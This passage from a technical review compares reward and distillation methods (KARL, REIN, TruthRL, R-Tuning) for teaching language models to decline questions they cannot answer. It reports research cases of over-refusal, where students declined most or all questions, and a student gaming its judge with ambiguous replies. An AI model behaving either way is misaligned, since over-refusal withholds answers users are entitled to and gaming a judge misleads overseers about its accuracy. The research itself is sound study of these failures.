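Gao and colleagues found that the 1, 0, −1 reward can make a student refuse everything. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, which encourages the student to refuse. It can then also start refusing questions it could have learned to answer. In their runs with the smallest batches, the student soon refused every question. All its responses then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from and learning stopped.

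KARL instead draws eight responses and checks whether any is right:

- **At least one is right.** A right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and a refusal lose 1.
- **None is right.** A refusal earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1.

During the first half of training, half the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This gives refusals no advantage over wrong answers while the student is still improving. After that, all questions use the rule above.

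Suppose the student rarely declines. A single refusal among eight responses earns a point only if the other seven are all wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, while an answer earns a point with probability p. Declining is therefore better only when p is below about 20%. On the botanist question, a student that attempted all eight answers would get at least one right 57% of the time, and when at least one answer is right, KARL penalizes any refusal as heavily as a wrong town.

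The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. The last two columns apply the scoring rule to 100 questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 6.4 | −30.4 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
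| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

Which method scores highest depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Rewarding only right answers is best if the penalty is less than about half a point, KARL is best between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and TruthRL's reward is best from there to about 3. Above that, a model that refused every question would outscore all three. KARL's advantage at a penalty of 1 point (c = 1) didn't hold for Qwen2.5-7B, where KARL scored 2.1 and TruthRL's reward scored 6.8, although the student trained with TruthRL's reward declined 83% of the questions.

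KARL did especially well on BioASQ, the biomedical test, without training on it. The Llama model's wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, while its right answers rose from 55.8% to 57.7%.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule with 16 responses. The model first reasons, then writes a short reflection on whether its draft answer is reliable, and finally answers or declines. Separate rewards encourage correct answers, accurate reflections, and refusals when all 16 responses fail. Training used only GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

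On average across two mathematics tests and two tests of commonsense and science questions, Qwen2.5-7B trained with REIN got 71.5% of answers right and 18.9% wrong, and gave no usable answer to 9.6% of questions. With TruthRL's reward, it got 67.4% right and 23.3% wrong. With GRPO and no reward for refusals, it got 70.7% right and 29.3% wrong.

A student can learn to notice that an answer is doubtful without learning to decline the question. When the model was trained on reflections without the reward for refusals, it endorsed fewer of its own wrong drafts on GSM8K but still answered every question.

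REIN mostly declined very hard questions. On MATH-500, 78% of its refusals were on problems that the model failed in all 64 test attempts, and it declined 66% of such problems. But those figures imply that roughly three quarters of its wrong answers were on problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts. A rule based on whether the student succeeds at least once gives it little reason to decline a question it usually gets wrong.

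### What these methods require

Training a student to refuse can make it refuse too much. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model with R-Tuning on Natural Questions, and it then declined 88% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The original model had answered 82% of them correctly. TruthRL's reward lowered the same model's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, from 64.3% to 53.4%, while KARL lowered it only to 62.5%.

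The number of samples affects both cost and behavior. Huang and colleagues calculate how high a success rate could still be after K failures and no successes. With 95% confidence,

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

If every sample fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the student's success rate p is 31% for 8 samples, 17% for 16 and 5% for 64. Eight failures therefore show that p is probably below 50%, but not that the student lacks the fact.

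For rules that look for one success, the threshold also depends on the number of samples. By the same calculation as before, KARL's would be about 32% with 4 samples and 13% with 16. Using 4 samples instead of 8 did increase refusals from 41% to 57% and lower accuracy from 43% to 32%. But using 16 changed little, and REIN declined to answer slightly more often with 16 samples than with 4, so the hidden threshold can't fully explain these results.

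The training questions need to include some that the student can't answer. When Gao and colleagues used questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, KARL's student declined only 0.5% of test questions and answered 51% wrongly. With questions that the original model got right about 10% of the time, the results were nearly as good as with the standard mixture.

All of these rewards also require someone or something to check the answers. Gao and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. When the judge also decided which responses counted as refusals, the student learned to write ambiguous replies that could pass as correct if they contained the answer and as uncertain if they did not. The researchers stopped this by searching for phrases such as "I don't know" before using the judge to check correctness. They acknowledge that their three categories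 suit short answers better than long ones. A biography of the botanist, for example, might contain ten claims, each with its own chance of being right.

### When a passage determines the answer

Hou and colleagues' contrastive on-policy distillation improved abstention on SQuAD2.0 without measuring the student's success rate. Its loss compares the student's probabilities with those of the strong and weak teachers and doesn't depend on whether the student's answer was right.

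This can work on SQuAD2.0 because the passage determines the correct label, which is the same for every model and doesn't change during training. But judging a student's memory requires evidence about that memory, such as the student's success rate or hidden states.

### Adding the signal to distillation

One option is to measure the student's success rate on each question before each round of distillation, and use the teacher only on questions where that rate is above a set threshold. For the other questions, the training target would be "I don't know". This is easy to combine with training on either the teacher's text or the student's, but the developer has to keep measuring the success rate.

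Another option is to add a reward for the whole answer to the teacher's token scores. The toy model of abstention shows how the two would interact. Let w be the weight on the reward, and let s = q − c(1 − q) be the student's average score when it answers, where q is its chance of being right. With reverse KL over whole answers, the student's odds of declining become

a ÷ (1 − a) = (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × exp(K − w × s)

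where 0.02 is the teacher's abstention rate and K is again the divergence between the two models' attempted answers. With c = 1, the student would decline this often:

| Weight on the reward | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 25% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.6% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 5.6% | 95% |

The reward corrects the teacher's influence above and below the threshold. At q = 0.5, answering and declining earn the same reward, so the teacher's habits determine whether the student answers or declines. The reward would also help when the teacher's scores affect only the immediate token, because it credits or penalizes the opening words as well as the town. With a weight of 5, a student with q = 0.1 would then decline 53% of the time instead of 2%.

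As Goldberg pointed out, a reward can't reinforce refusals that the student never writes. When Gao and colleagues used only the reward for right answers in the first half of training, the student stopped writing refusals and didn't start again in the second half. Distillation from a teacher that always answers could cause the same problem.

Choosing questions by the teacher's success rate is a poor substitute for using the student's. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that on-policy distillation from a teacher with extra reinforcement learning worked even on training problems the teacher never solved, so the students weren't learning the correct answers to those problems. A teacher made with the same recipe as the student didn't help, even on problems it always solved.

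The student's own preferences also cannot replace a check on its answers. Fang and colleagues' method reinforces changes the student has already made, and it normally uses the teacher to decide which ones. When they removed the teacher, accuracy fell to zero on all six tests and responses shrank to about six tokens.

CaOPD combines distillation with the student's success rate by using the rate as a target for stated confidence. The search method KbSD comes closer to the scoring rule, because its teacher is given the rate and can recommend declining. But the teacher is also given the correct answer and a rating of the search results, so the success rate alone may not explain the improvement.
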